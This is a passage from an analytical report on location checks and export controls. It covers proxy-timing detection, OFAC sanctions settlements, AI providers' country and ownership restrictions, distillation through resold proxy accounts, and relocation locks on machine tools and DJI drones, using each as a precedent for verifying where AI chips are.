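Because addresses are weak evidence, researchers have looked for signs of a relay in the timing of the traffic. Internet software has a network layer that carries packets of data between addresses, a transport layer that confirms they arrived, and an application layer that carries the web page or film. On a direct connection, one device answers at all three layers, so the delays are similar.

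A residential proxy acknowledges packets itself but has to forward the application's messages to the distant viewer and wait for an answer, so the application delay is longer than the transport delay. With most VPNs, the gap is between the network and application delays, because the VPN server passes transport messages through to the viewer. Xue, Stanley and colleagues point out in *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic* that these gaps come from the extra distance, so disguising the proxy's traffic as something else does not remove them.

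Ramesh, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *CalcuLatency*, built a test for websites on this principle. The website sends 100 short messages to the visitor's browser and records the shortest reply time. Each message contains a fresh random number that the browser must return, so nobody can send the answer early. The website then measures how long the visitor's IP address takes to respond at the network layer. If the address doesn't respond, it uses the closest router that does. The test is:

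gap = application delay − network delay

In the researchers' example, a person in India visits an American website through a VPN server in Canada. The browser's reply takes 250 milliseconds because it comes from India, while the VPN server replies in 35 milliseconds. The difference is 215 milliseconds, far above the 50 milliseconds at which the website suspects a relay.

In trials with the researchers' own equipment and with volunteers in 37 countries, the test wrongly flagged 2 of 210 direct connections (0.95%). Another volunteer who had reported a direct connection was using Apple's Private Relay, a privacy service, apparently without realising it. The test missed 136 of 964 VPN connections (14.1%). The researchers report a miss rate of 2.9% because they count only the 28 misses where the VPN server was more than 650 miles (about 1,050 km) from the user.

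A nearby proxy is difficult to detect because it adds little delay. London is about 5,570 km from New York, and signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a New York proxy adds at least 2 × 5,570 / 200 ≈ 56 milliseconds to the round trip for a user in London. A proxy in Paris might add less than 4 milliseconds, which ordinary variation in network traffic can easily hide.

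Delay measurements also showed that some VPN companies misstated where their servers were. Six addresses that one or more companies advertised as being in Latin America answered a server in the American Midwest too quickly for that to be true. *Through the Looking Glass* reports that 9 of 18 operators of public network-testing servers had likewise given at least one location that the delays ruled out.

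### How a proxy can hide the gap

The 2024 results are already partly out of date, because proxy companies could change how they relay traffic. Ali and colleagues studied another team's detector, which uses the timing of the first packets in a connection. Normally the proxy connects to the website and then waits for the distant customer's opening message. The researchers simulated an attack in which the proxy collects that message first and forwards it as soon as it has connected. This removes the wait that the detector relies on, and the share of proxied connections it caught fell from 99% to 8%. The researchers noted that no residential proxy company was known to use such tricks yet.

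This trick alone would not beat CalcuLatency, because the proxy cannot collect a reply to a random number before the website has sent that number. However, a proxy could close the gap between the two delays that CalcuLatency compares by slowing its own network-layer responses to match the viewer's. Ramesh and colleagues assumed that users rent their proxies and cannot make them slow these responses, though the test can sometimes check its result using nearby routers.

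The signal-delay check for chips avoids this weakness because it uses only one delay, and lengthening that delay just makes the chip appear further away.

Ali and colleagues also built their own detector for websites, which looks at patterns in the first 20 packets. In their main test it caught 98% of proxied connections and wrongly flagged 0.2% of direct ones. That sounds excellent, but most visitors to a website are honest. Suppose a service receives a million connections, of which 0.5% are proxied:

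proxied connections: 1,000,000 × 0.005 = 5,000

honest connections wrongly flagged: 995,000 × 0.002 = 1,990

Even if the detector catches all 5,000 proxies, about 28% of the connections it flags do not use a proxy. The researchers found the same share in a small test at that ratio, with 10 proxied connections and 2,000 direct ones. They trained and tested the detector on traffic from a simulated phone and a single proxy company, and did not try to evade this website version.

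Better detection also helps censors, because people evading censorship produce much the same timing patterns as people evading regional restrictions on films. Xue and colleagues tested timing-based detection from the position of a government watching its citizens' traffic. They could detect at least one connection for about 80% of the popular sites that a user visited through a disguised proxy.

### Why streaming services can tolerate leakage

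A streaming service has to persuade its licensors that it is making a reasonable effort to block VPNs. It gains little from going further, because a subscriber with a VPN still pays, while a subscriber blocked by mistake may cancel. If a service with 300 million subscribers wrongly flagged 0.2% of them, it would annoy 600,000 people. Around the time of the 2016 crackdown, Netflix's chief product officer described blocking proxies as a game of cat and mouse.

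Netflix later began offering suspected proxy users the titles it holds worldwide rights to, instead of blocking them completely, so people flagged by mistake could still watch something. It also needs territorial checks less as it makes more of its own programmes.

A chip regulator could investigate a larger share of its alarms than a streaming service can. If it monitored 100,000 chips and wrongly flagged 0.2%, it would have 200 false alarms, probably in a few data centres that an official could call or visit. But as with DVD regions, it could tolerate much less leakage than a film company can.

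### Online betting

Betting companies have much more to lose than streaming services from misjudging a customer's location, because under American law the legality of a bet depends partly on where the customer is. A company that takes bets from across the state line risks its licence. A 2006 federal law restricts gambling payments, and it exempts online bets within a single state only if the state requires checks designed to keep out minors and people in other states. New Jersey opened its online casinos on that basis in November 2013.

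An IP address is not precise enough to show which state a gambler is in, since a mobile customer in Philadelphia might appear to be in New Jersey. Betting apps therefore also collect the phone's satellite position and look for nearby Wi-Fi networks and phone masts. They check for software that fakes a phone's position, and for remote-desktop programs, which could let someone in another state control a computer inside the permitted one. In the first weeks of online gambling in New Jersey, these checks blocked some gamblers who were inside the state.

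The checks continue after the customer has logged in. Technical standards that several states have adopted set the time between checks on a mobile customer by the distance to the border, assuming a speed of 70 miles an hour. A phone 35 miles from the border therefore needs another check after half an hour. Moving chips takes longer because a smuggler has to dismantle, ship and reinstall the servers. Even a daily check would therefore leave little time to move them unnoticed.

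Strict location checks work in betting because customers who refuse to share their location cannot place a bet. Honest customers therefore switch off their VPNs and turn on their Wi-Fi. An AI chip, by contrast, doesn't need a server's permission for each calculation unless its maker builds in that requirement.

### GeoComply's proposal for AI chips

GeoComply, which supplies location checks to betting operators, wants Congress to require something similar for chips. Its paper *The Chip Security Act* (2026), published in February with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, supports the bill of that name and predicts that location verification would become the main way to comply with it. That could bring GeoComply new business. The paper also cites financial sanctions as a precedent.

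GeoComply's best argument concerns chips that move after an inspection. It cites a report in The Information that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used processors from data centres in other countries, and that these were dismantled and shipped to China after the sites passed inspection. If the allegation is true, a single inspection was not enough, and repeated checks would at least have shown that the chips had stopped responding.

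GeoComply's betting work is weaker evidence for the proposal. The company locates bettors largely through phone sensors that data-centre processors lack, and it accepts that chips need a different method. It proposes the signal-delay check, with trusted servers that also ping one another to check that nobody has moved or tampered with any of them. Its years of experience with gamblers would help it run a large system and spot fraud, but they do not show how accurately it could locate a chip. The proposal gives no measurements or error rates.

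GeoComply acknowledges that indirect cables and congestion add delay, but says that more servers narrow down the location, because the chip must be where all their circles overlap. That is true only of servers that get a quick answer, so a few servers close to the chips are more useful than dozens far away. If a chip in southern Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 200 km of that server. If it takes 80 milliseconds to answer a server in Tokyo, it could be anywhere within 8,000 km of Tokyo, which doesn't narrow the location any further.

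The proposal also depends on each chip's private key being "unextractable", which the history of disc players and consoles gives good reason to doubt.

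## Software and cloud services closed to sanctioned countries

GeoComply cites financial sanctions as a precedent for its chip proposal. They are a better precedent than streaming in one respect, because the US government enforces them and would also enforce any rule on AI chips. It can penalize a company that serves customers in Iran, whereas streaming services block viewers to satisfy film studios. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers the sanctions, which bar American companies from most business with certain territories, such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and with listed people and companies anywhere.

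### Liability without intent

A company can be liable for breaking these rules even if it neither knew nor had reason to know that it was doing prohibited business, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control*. Under the main sanctions statute, the maximum civil penalty in January 2025 was $377,700 for each violation, and a single online trade can count as one.

OFAC recommends controls that suit a company's risks, including geolocation tools, but does not prescribe a technology. According to the law firm Cooley's *OFAC Issues Sanctions Compliance Guidance for Virtual Currency Industry* (2021), OFAC's 2021 guidance for cryptocurrency companies suggested screening for known VPN addresses and improbable logins, such as a user who connects from the United States and shortly afterwards from Japan.

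OFAC's penalty calculations give companies a reason to examine their own records. In a non-egregious case, OFAC starts from half the value of the transactions if the company reports itself, and from a fixed schedule of amounts if it does not. In an egregious case that the company does not report, OFAC starts from the legal maximum.

ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange run from Denver, did not voluntarily report its sanctions violations. OFAC (2025) found that the company held users' IP addresses, its "only available indicator" of their location, but did not screen them. It traded with users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria from December 2016 to October 2018, and adopted a compliance programme only after receiving a subpoena. The starting penalty was $39.5 million. If ShapeShift had reported the violations itself, the starting penalty would have been half the value of the transactions, or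 about $6.3 million. OFAC settled for much less, partly because ShapeShift had closed and had little money.

OFAC treated the unused IP addresses as a reason ShapeShift should have known where its users were. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool creates a similar record for chips. If BIS took the same approach as OFAC, a chipmaker that ignored a location mismatch would find it hard to claim it didn't know where its chips were. But that could discourage chipmakers from collecting location data, unless the law required them to collect it or held them liable whether or not they did.

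### What SAP, Microsoft and Kraken missed

According to OFAC (2021), internal audits at SAP, a German maker of business software, found in 2006, 2007, 2010 and 2014 that the company did not screen IP addresses and so could not tell where customers were downloading its products. The executive board heard about the problem in 2010. SAP's American download provider could already do the screening, but SAP did not introduce it until 2015.

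The customers named in the sales documents were outside Iran. Resellers in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia sold licences to companies in third countries, which passed the software on to Iranian users. Some SAP managers knew this, and whistleblowers had been reporting such sales since 2011. When SAP eventually investigated, its IP records confirmed that people in Iran were downloading the software. A simple location check would have revealed the users in Iran, at least until they turned to VPNs.

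SAP reported itself and settled with OFAC. It also agreed to pay the Commerce Department $3.29 million and complete three audits in three years, according to BIS's *SAP Resolves Allegations Of Export Control Law Violations* (2021). A legal analysis on JD Supra put SAP's total payments to the authorities at over $8 million and its spending on better compliance at more than $27 million. SAP blocked downloads from embargoed countries, dropped resellers that sold to Iranian companies, deactivated thousands of cloud users in Iran and dismissed five employees.

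Microsoft's main problem was identifying its customers. Most of the violations that OFAC (2023) describes involved sanctioned Russian companies or people in Crimea, which Russia had annexed. Microsoft sold through resellers, which often did not tell it who the final customer was. Even when it had a name, its screening could miss the Cyrillic or Chinese spelling. After Microsoft rejected a subsidiary of Stroygazmontazh, a sanctioned Russian construction company, Microsoft employees in Russia placed the subsidiary's orders under a false name.

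Microsoft's screening also missed companies that were not on the sanctions list but belonged to someone who was. IP addresses cannot reveal such ownership. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company is off limits if sanctioned parties together own at least half of it, directly or indirectly. If a sanctioned firm owns 60% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B, both A and B are off limits, even though the sanctioned firm's economic share of B is only 30% (0.6 × 0.5).

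After discovering the violations, Microsoft closed the accounts and deactivated the customers' licence keys. It started screening customers continuously instead of only at each sale, and hired or assigned investigators who together covered 16 foreign languages.

Kraken, an American cryptocurrency exchange, checked customers' locations only when they opened an account. People who had signed up elsewhere traded from Iran for more than three and a half years, according to OFAC (2022). Samsung's region lock on the Galaxy Note 3 had the same gap, because it checked only the first SIM card. Kraken responded by blocking IP addresses in sanctioned countries whenever customers used their accounts, and it agreed to spend $100,000 on further controls.

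### When a block silently stops working

TradeStation, a Florida brokerage, had two separate location blocks and lost both without noticing. The first was a firewall that rejected IP addresses from sanctioned countries. The second was a tool that checked the user's address at login. OFAC (2026) sets out how they failed:

1. In April 2018 TradeStation introduced new software for its mobile app. From then on, the login tool saw the address of TradeStation's own American server instead of the user's, so every mobile user appeared to be in the United States.
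2. In June 2021 an employee switched off the firewall to install an update and forgot to switch it back on.
3. TradeStation had a program that imitated login attempts from sanctioned countries, but its internet and cloud providers blocked these attempts before they reached the company. TradeStation abandoned the program in November 2021 and did not replace it.
4. A subscription to daily alerts about blocked logins had expired that autumn. Compliance staff did not act on the missing alerts for more than eight months.

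Customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea made 481 trades through the app in a year. None of them needed a VPN.

A chip registry could fail in the same ways. If it recorded the address of a data centre's gateway instead of testing each chip, a chip moved to another country could still appear to be at the approved site. A regulator could guard against this by running a few test chips outside their approved locations and checking that the system flagged them.

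The OFAC settlements in these cases were as follows:

| Company | Apparent violations | Value of transactions | OFAC settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP (2021) | 190 | $3.7 million | $2.1 million |
| Kraken (2022) | 826 | $1.7 million | $0.4 million |
| Microsoft (2023) | 1,339 | $12.1 million | $3.0 million |
| ShapeShift (2025) | 17,183 | $12.6 million | $0.75 million |
| TradeStation (2026) | 481 | $4.4 million | $1.1 million |

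These sums are far below the legal maximum, which for Microsoft was over $404 million, but they can still be large compared with what a company earns from the business. TradeStation made less than $2,000 from the trades that cost it $1.1 million. For many companies, it is therefore sensible to block the whole country, including people they could lawfully serve.

### Who gets blocked

*403 Forbidden* (McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018), named after the error code a website sends when it refuses a visitor, was the first large study of this kind of blocking. The researchers tested about 8,000 of the 10,000 most popular websites from 177 countries, using the residential proxy company Luminati (now Bright Data) to appear as local visitors. They looked for the refusal pages of content delivery networks, companies that distribute websites' pages from servers around the world and let site owners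 block chosen countries.

The median country had three blocked sites. Syria had the most, with 71, and Iran, Sudan, Cuba and Russia also had high rates. The researchers tried to separate country blocks from other refusals. In an early trial from 16 countries, 286 of 1,068 apparent blocks disappeared when they opened the site in an ordinary browser, probably because the sites had mistaken the testing software for a malicious bot.

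That method missed sites that blocked visitors without a recognisable refusal page. *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2024) looked for every kind of failure, using a volunteer's home connection in Cuba in May 2023. Of the initial 10,093 sites, 6,396 worked from the United States and Britain, and 546 of those (about 8.5%) were blocked in Cuba.

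Cuba's government also censors the internet, so the researchers had to work out who was responsible for each failure by tracing how far their messages travelled. They attributed a failure to censorship if the message stopped at the exchange point that carries all of Cuba's traffic, and to the website if it stopped near the website's own network. They found 14 censored sites. It was harder for users to tell who was blocking them, since about 88% of the sites that blocked Cubans did not explain why.

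The 2018 study had found only 66 popular sites blocked in Cuba, but the studies' methods differ too much to show how much blocking grew. Sanctions also may not explain all 546 cases. The researchers found that 167 of the sites mentioned complying with the embargo in their published terms, though blocked users in Cuba could not read those terms. Other sites may have blocked Cuba to prevent fraud or unwanted traffic.

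American rules allow many internet services in Cuba, especially free ones. Yet 44% of the blocked sites in categories that the US government encourages, such as education and communication tools, offered a free version. GitLab, which programmers use to share and develop code, was one of the blocked services. Ablove and colleagues found no case in which the United States had punished a company for offering a free online service in Cuba. *How Geoblocking Limits Digital Access in Sanctioned States*, by three of the same researchers (Oppenheimer, Ablove and Ensafi, 2024), attributes the voluntary blocking to the complexity of the rules.

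Blocks on sanctioned countries shut out some people whom American policy is meant to help. TIME reported that Cuban artists and activists had begun building a community around digital art when the art marketplace OpenSea blocked them, citing the embargo. Gabriel Guerra Bianchi, a photographer in Havana, said Cubans sometimes could not tell whether a block came from their own government or from abroad.

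### How sanctioned users get through

Ablove and colleagues also questioned ten internet users in Cuba, nine of whom used VPNs or similar tools to reach blocked services. Half of the ten were software developers or network administrators, so the figure is weak evidence about Cubans in general. But it suggests that a country block mainly stops people who lack the skill, money or patience to get around it. One respondent complained that the tools made the connection slower and more expensive.

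The Internet Society says sanctions limit access to secure VPNs in Iran and push people towards insecure free ones. Some free VPNs, like Hola, turn their users' connections into residential proxies, so blocking may increase the supply of home connections that people can use to evade location checks.

Sometimes a company's own staff tell users how to get around a block. Exodus, an American company, makes a digital wallet that connects users to cryptocurrency exchanges. In 2018 one of those exchanges began blocking Iranian IP addresses, and users in Iran asked Exodus for help. On 12 occasions, support staff explained that exchanges barred Iranians because of American law and recommended a VPN anyway, according to OFAC (2025).

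OFAC found 254 apparent violations in all but judged only those 12 egregious. Its starting penalty was:

12 × $377,700 + 242 × $1,000 = $4,774,400

The 12 messages therefore accounted for about 95% of it. Exodus settled for $3.1 million, including $630,000 to spend on better controls. As with the bribed staff at AT&T, the weak point was an employee who could talk to the customer, though no one bribed the Exodus employee.

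### Leaving Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, many technology companies withdrew further than the law then required. Ablove and colleagues recount that Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, and the messaging service Slack removed support so quickly that OFAC had to clarify that it wanted information to keep flowing. A study summarised by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship, found that 286 of the 10,000 most popular sites were blocking Russian visitors that May.

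Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia in March 2022, but many existing customers kept their services for another two years. In December 2023 the European Union banned the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to Russian companies and gave suppliers until 20 March 2024 to end existing contracts. Microsoft then began cutting Russian companies off from its cloud products. A similar American ban on cloud services and technical support for such software took effect in September 2024.

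How much a customer lost depended on how often the product needed its maker:

| Type of product | After the vendor left | How customers coped |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent licence, on the customer's own computers | The software kept working, without official updates or support | They kept the old version and hired local specialists |
| Subscription, on the customer's own computers | The software stopped when the licence expired | They used cracked copies or bought licences through other countries |
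| Cloud service | Access ended when the vendor closed the account | They moved their data out in time, or opened accounts through foreign companies |

SAP announced in April 2022 that it would stop supporting its software in Russia. Companies that ran SAP on their own machines could keep using it, and local firms took over much of the support. Autodesk, which makes the design program AutoCAD, had moved its customers to subscriptions, so Russian engineers would lose licensed access when theirs expired. Many could turn to cracked copies, altered so that they no longer checked for a valid licence. Pirates had been circulating such copies for years. Cracking is a class break, because one altered version works for everyone. Companies rarely admit to using cracked copies, so it is unclear how widely they are used.

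In spring 2022 the Russian government helped buyers get around the restrictions by legalising parallel imports, which are genuine goods that traders bring in without the trademark owner's consent. The economy ministry also proposed ending liability for using unlicensed software from countries that had imposed sanctions. Parallel imports work well for computers and other hardware. A trader can also buy a licence key in Kazakhstan or Turkey, but the vendor can cancel it, as Microsoft did with the keys in its OFAC case. A cloud account is even harder to import because the vendor continues to control access to the service.

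Russia also promoted its own software. A March 2022 decree banned state bodies and many state-owned companies from using foreign software in important critical infrastructure as of 1 January 2025. Many organisations missed the deadline, partly because specialised engineering programs are much harder to replace than office software.

An AI chip today is most like software with a permanent licence, because it keeps working after its maker withdraws. An operating licence that expires would make it more like a subscription. The Russian experience suggests that buyers would then try to crack it. A chip would be harder to crack than ordinary software, because secure boot can reject altered code, whereas an ordinary computer lets its owner change any program on it.

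### AI services and their country lists

A commercial AI model such as ChatGPT or Claude usually runs on servers that its provider controls, so customers cannot keep an old copy or crack it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish lists of the countries they serve, and neither includes China or Russia. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking traffic from unsupported countries to the interface that programmers use. Microsoft, which also sold OpenAI's models, said at the time that eligible customers in China could still use them through its data centres outside China. One company's country list therefore does not bind another company that sells the same model.

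Customers in unlisted countries can use VPNs, foreign phone numbers or resellers to get access. A company can also open an office in a listed country and buy from there without disguising its location.

On 5 September 2025 Anthropic changed its terms to refuse service to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China, wherever the customer operates. Anthropic argued that such customers could face legal pressure to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that some were using foreign subsidiaries to get access. The rule resembles OFAC's but applies only above 50%, so it would not automatically cover an equal joint venture between a Chinese and an American company.

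Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Netflix, by contrast, had resisted stricter payment checks for fear of losing customers. A company has more reason to enforce its restrictions if it sees the restricted customers as a threat.

### The proxy accounts disclosed in 2026

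The same month, Anthropic published an account of what it called distillation attacks. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. It is a common technique, but Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude's answers to build a competitor. The company accused three Chinese AI developers of doing so through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude:

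| Developer | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

According to Anthropic, the developers bought access from commercial proxy services that resell it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another took its place. That month, OpenAI told a congressional committee that people linked to DeepSeek had also used intermediaries to hide where their requests came from.

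The 16 million exchanges averaged about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts, which a busy honest customer could easily reach, so checking accounts one by one would have revealed little. Anthropic said it found the campaigns by linking accounts through signs such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and similar requests. In Moonshot's case, request metadata also matched the public profiles of senior staff.

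Closing the accounts stopped further copying but could not recover the answers already collected. The cloud model shares some of the weakness of software on a customer's own computer, because the customer keeps whatever the service has sent.

### What an ownership check adds

A VPN cannot defeat an ownership check. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary can truthfully prove that it is in Singapore, and Anthropic will still refuse to serve it. SAP's resellers and Microsoft's unlisted Russian customers show why this matters, since in both cases the name on the order did not identify the party that mattered for sanctions.

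But ownership is harder to measure than location. No technical signal reveals who owns a company, so the seller depends on company registers, documents and the customer's own statements. A buyer can use a shell company whose registered owner is a stand-in, or keep the forbidden investor's share at 49%. Owners also change, so checking them only at sign-up would repeat the mistake Kraken made with location. An ownership rule would also block some innocent customers, such as a European company whose Chinese parent takes no part in running it.

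Ownership checks also depend on the seller knowing who the customer is. Anthropic's ownership rule could not by itself stop 24,000 accounts opened under false pretences, because a false identity hides the true owner. Such checks work better for a few large customers with contracts and published financial statements than for thousands of small ones that sign up online.

Buyers of AI chips are closer to the first group. A data centre with 10,000 processors needs a building, a power supply and tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, all of which leave records an investigator can follow. A location check could show whether the chips were still at the approved site, and an ownership check could show whether the site belonged to an approved company. Neither check would identify a customer who rented the chips remotely, so the data centre would also have to check its customers.

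## Location locks on machine tools, drones and satellite terminals

Japanese manufacturers have been fitting location locks to machine tools since 2001, partly to keep the tools out of foreign weapons plants. Machine tools are a closer precedent for AI chips than discs or consoles are, because governments control their export, a single machine can cost more than $200,000, and some illegal buyers supply armies.

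The machines are mostly lathes and mills that cut metal under computer numerical control (CNC), precisely enough for missile parts. American Machinist's *Machine Tools as WMDs* gives the example of a nuclear weapon's uranium core, which must have exact dimensions to explode. Japan's economy ministry, METI, licenses exports of the most precise models. Buyers sign a promise not to make weapons with the machine and not to resell or export it without consent, but they often break this promise. In *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021), a request for incentives to fit the locks, the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (JMTBA) and the export-control centre CISTEC told METI that machine tools accounted for most breaches of such promises.

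### How relocation detection works

A relocation detector is a motion sensor connected to the machine's controller. If it detects a move, the controller won't run until somebody enters a code from the manufacturer. Marubeni Citizen-Cincom fitted detectors to machines for Asian countries from 2001. American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance* reports that Mazak later put them on all its new machines, with a code that changes after every move so that owners can't reuse an old one.

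The detector only has to notice that the machine has left the place where the manufacturer last approved it. A cheap motion sensor could not work out where the machine had gone. It measures acceleration, and a constant error a in that measurement produces a growing error in the estimated position:

position error = ½ × a × t²

With an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the position estimate is off by 18 metres after a minute and 65 km after an hour. It is simpler to stop the machine after any real move and have a person check the new site.

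METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第１の２の項（１２）１に掲げる貨物の輸出許可等に係る事前同意について* (2009), a notice on prior consent, took the same approach. The manufacturer had to guarantee that the detector would stop a machine moved to another factory, building or even floor. It also had to keep the code secret and get the exporter's agreement before releasing it. In return, buyers no longer had to promise to ask the exporter before moving the machine within the same country, as long as its owner and user stayed the same.

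In March 2014 METI began requiring detectors on controlled machines shipped to dealers in many countries before there was a final buyer. In CISTEC's *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), exporters objected that the detector made small lathes uncompetitive and that firms without a local service network had to send staff from Japan to enter the code. Machines with detectors now also qualify for a bulk export licence to some countries, according to METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (2025).

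### Checking the site before unlocking

Much of the security depends on how the manufacturer decides to unlock a machine. A Taiwanese specification, *移機檢知系統功能規格* (2024), describes a cheap version of relocation detection without a motion sensor. Three to six months after shipment, the controller displays a QR code. The customer scans it with a phone, a website checks the phone's location, and the customer receives an unlock code. If nobody enters the code within seven days, the machine locks.

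Because a customer could photograph the QR code and scan the picture at a permitted location, the specification requires the manufacturer or someone it trusts to visit the machine and type in the code. A more expensive version has a motion sensor with backup power, which keeps recording while the machine is switched off. To unlock the machine, a technician connects a laptop to it, and the manufacturer checks the laptop's location remotely. The manufacturer still has to trust the technician, because a laptop can report a false position.

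DMG MORI, a large German-Japanese manufacturer, has a stricter procedure. Its *Export Control* says staff register the satellite coordinates of the intended site and the name of the employee who will go there. That employee takes a second reading on site, which must match the registered coordinates. This protects better against dishonest customers than against dishonest employees, and the phone-unlocking cases show how much damage a bribed employee can do.

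Honest owners also trigger the locks. Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* describes an American who owned a Mori Seiki mill outright and found that it shut down if he moved it at all. JMTBA's *Manage machine tools made in Japan with precaution* (2024) warns that strong vibration can also stop a machine, and tells users to contact the supplier even if they are moving it to escape a disaster. Data centres routinely replace and rearrange servers, so a similar rule would mean many supplier visits.

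### How machine tools reached weapons plants

By 29 April 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence had listed 1,635 machine tools from 444 foreign manufacturers at 218 Russian plants that make weapons, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ukrainian Govt exposes foreign technology fuelling Russia's war*. *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025), by the Ukrainian research group StateWatch, reports that about 80% of the 1,400 machines identified by then had probably arrived before the full-scale invasion of February 2022. These figures don't show how many location locks failed, because a relocation detector has no effect on a machine that stays where its maker installed it.

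New machines have also reached Russia, mainly through intermediaries. *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms* (Prots, 2025) cites a Ukrainian official's account that Japanese officials found more than 300 Tsugami lathes had gone missing after their sale to seven Chinese companies, and that about 30 had turned up in Russia. METI told Tsugami to stop selling through the intermediaries and stop supporting the machines in Russia, because nobody could disable them remotely. Prots does not say whether the lathes had relocation detectors.

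Russian imports of Tsugami lathes and parts rose from $2–3 million a year in 2020 and 2021 to over $62 million in 2024, according to StateWatch's *“Lost” Machines* (2025). Its journalists posed as a Russian radar manufacturer and asked a Chinese dealer for a lathe. The dealer said it could not supply Japanese-made machines but offered any model from Tsugami's factory in China, without asking who the customer was. Japan's export rules, whether or not a detector helped enforce them, had apparently led the dealer to switch to Chinese-made machines.

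Russian buyers also get machines second-hand. The Washington research group C4ADS found them buying old Tsugami machines from China, and Militarnyi's *Moscow Acquires Used CNC Machines from China for Arms Production* shows one from 2001. Used machines seem to have been a small part of Tsugami's later trade, since The Insider's *Yen don't stink* found that only 4 of 206 shipments in 2024 were marked as used. *Arming the Enemy* (Morozova, Możański and Popovych, 2026) describes a broker in Turkey who told undercover reporters that new machines had become harder to get because the seller wanted to know the final user, and who offered a barely used one instead. It also reports at least 48 deliveries from Turkey to Russia of machines made at DMG MORI's Polish factory.

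DMG MORI now says that all its machines have relocation devices, but many of the ones that reached Russia probably did not. In 2023 the company said it was still developing a way to track and remotely disable its machines, according to Agentstvo's *Russian military-industrial complex continued receiving German machine tools* (2023). In August 2024, DMG MORI (2024) was still "expanding the installation" of the devices.

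The company admitted that its employees in Russia had sold 122 Russian-built machines after it stopped doing business there, but said they had acted without authority and that the three buyers it could identify were civilian. Agentstvo's *One of the world's largest machine tool manufacturers might have been supplying* (2024) cites documents suggesting that the company's plant in Ulyanovsk kept assembling and selling machines until the Russian state took control in February 2024. A location lock would have done little to prevent these sales if the people selling the machines could also release it.

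Other Russian factories buy Chinese or Taiwanese machines that contain a Japanese Fanuc or German Siemens controller. *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia* (Steblivskyi and Liemienov) traced two supposed Chinese brands to established manufacturers whose logos the Russian distributor had covered up. *How Banned Japanese CNC Machine Tools Secretly Flow Into Russia’s War Machine* (Moiseienko) reports that another Russian supplier reserved the right to rename a lathe in the contract to get it past export controls. A detector that the Japanese lathe maker fits to its own products does not affect this trade.

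China and North Korea have used commercial channels too. A Nikkei investigation reported that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory bought Western machine tools through tenders (summarised by the Online Journalism Awards in *Western machine tools evade sanctions to fuel China’s nuclear program*). Albright and Faragasso (2025) report in *New Information on Shenyang Machine Tool Company’s Illicit Sales to North Korea* that a Chinese manufacturer supplied North Korea with machines containing controlled Western software.

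There is much less evidence that anyone has defeated a relocation detector. The investigations into Tsugami, DMG MORI and Fanuc follow customs records and dealers, and none describes a bypass. Replacing the controller is an obvious way to defeat the lock, since the controller enforces it. Steblivskyi and Liemienov obtained documents showing that companies in Almaz-Antey, Russia's main maker of air-defence systems, were planning to replace Siemens controllers with Russian ones. The stated aim was to do without foreign suppliers, but the change would probably remove a lock as well.

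There is some evidence that detectors work. In their 2021 request, JMTBA and CISTEC asked METI not to count an unauthorised move or sale as a breach if photographs showed that the detector had stopped the machine. They would have had little reason to ask if detectors never stopped machines in such cases. But a photograph shows only that the machine was locked that day, and nobody has published how many machines stayed locked. Smugglers may have found ways around the detectors and kept quiet, or bought machines without them.

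### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's small camera drones, began adding no-fly zones around airports to its software in 2013. The drone compared its satellite position with a stored map and would not take off in a restricted zone or fly into one. Pilots could unlock some zones through a verified account, but they had to send DJI proof of permission to unlock the most sensitive ones.

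This check depended on a satellite signal and on the drone's software, and the owner could interfere with both. Some owners covered the antenna with foil so that the drone could not determine its location. In 2017 hobbyists discovered that DJI had left debugging settings in its desktop program, which let them turn off the no-fly zones. A Russian company, CopterSafe, sold ready-made modifications. DJI fixed the flaws and tried to stop owners from reinstalling old software, and hobbyists looked for new flaws. As with a console jailbreak, one modification usually worked on every drone of the same model.

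Also in 2017, DJI added no-fly zones over much of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was dropping grenades from small drones. There is little public evidence that this hindered the group, which could keep flying drones that had not received the new map.

Both sides in Ukraine have used DJI drones in large numbers since 2022. That March, the Ukrainian government asked DJI to stop Russian forces from using them. DJI said it could not switch off individual drones but could create a no-fly zone over the whole country. The zone would have grounded Ukraine's own DJI drones too, and it would not have affected drones that stayed offline. DJI did not impose it, but suspended sales in both countries in April. Both armies kept buying the drones through shops and traders elsewhere.

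Russian volunteers developed modified drone firmware called 1001, which removes the no-fly zones and height limits and turns off a radio signal that reveals the pilot's position. The developers distributed it through their own servers and terminals, and in July 2025 they said hackers had broken into the system and forced them to suspend it. Drones that already had the firmware kept flying. This is a much clearer example than the machine-tool cases of people supplying an army with a way around a location lock.

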